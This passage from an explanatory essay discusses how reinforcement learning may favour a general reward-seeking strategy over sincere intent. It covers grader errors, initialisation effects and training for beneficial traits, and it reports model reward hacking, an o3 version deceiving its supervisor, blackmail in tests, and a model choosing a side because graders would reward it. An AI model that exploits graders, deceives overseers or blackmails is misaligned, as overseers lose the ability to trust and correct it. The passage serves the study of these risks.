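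A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a model practises for 1,000 rounds, and that each round makes any strategy that would have succeeded 1 per cent more common. A habit that suits only one task competes with a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which starts out 10,000 times rarer. If there is only one task, both succeed in every round and the general strategy stays just as rare. If there are 100 tasks, each habit gets only ten rounds of practice and grows by about 10 per cent, while the general strategy grows by a factor of

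1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

It ends up almost twice as common as the habit.

But a sincere wish to do what people intended is also a general strategy, and it would gain just as much from variety. It earns less reward only where graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeking model will exploit those mistakes and a sincere one won't. So the danger depends heavily on how often graders reward something their designers didn't want.

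It also depends on what the model is like when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the starting point can have a large effect on the outcome. If a model already tends to be honest, it will try honest responses more often, so more of its rewards will reinforce honesty. This may be one reason the benefits of Anthropic's documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning.

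Reward can also strengthen good traits directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness and other beneficial traits in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour well beyond what was rewarded. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated this on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training material wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

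### What human writing gives a model

Developers can refer to concepts a model has already learned, whereas genes had to shape motives without being able to refer to anything a brain learns. Before a model's answers are first graded, it has been trained on moral philosophy, court judgements, parents' advice and the arguments that people like Woolman made against slavery. No early human had anything like this to learn from. If developers want a model to be honest, they can use the word, because the model has already learned what it means.

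This weakens the comparison with evolution in a way that helps both sides. A model can easily learn what a grader is and how training works, so it can aim at its score as no early human could aim at leaving descendants. Human writing also contains many blackmailers and stories in which machines turn on their makers.

A model that has read all this can discuss right and wrong better than most people, but that is little evidence of what motivates it. The psychopathic prisoners Aharoni studied also knew which acts were wrong, and the late version of o3 understood that it was about to deceive its supervisor. Knowledge and conduct are still somewhat related in models, since those with better knowledge of Claude's constitution also tended to blackmail less.

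Even good conduct can be hard to interpret. In some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues, a model noticed that someone seemed to be checking whether it would side with its users or with the grader. It sided with the users and said it did so because graders would reward that.
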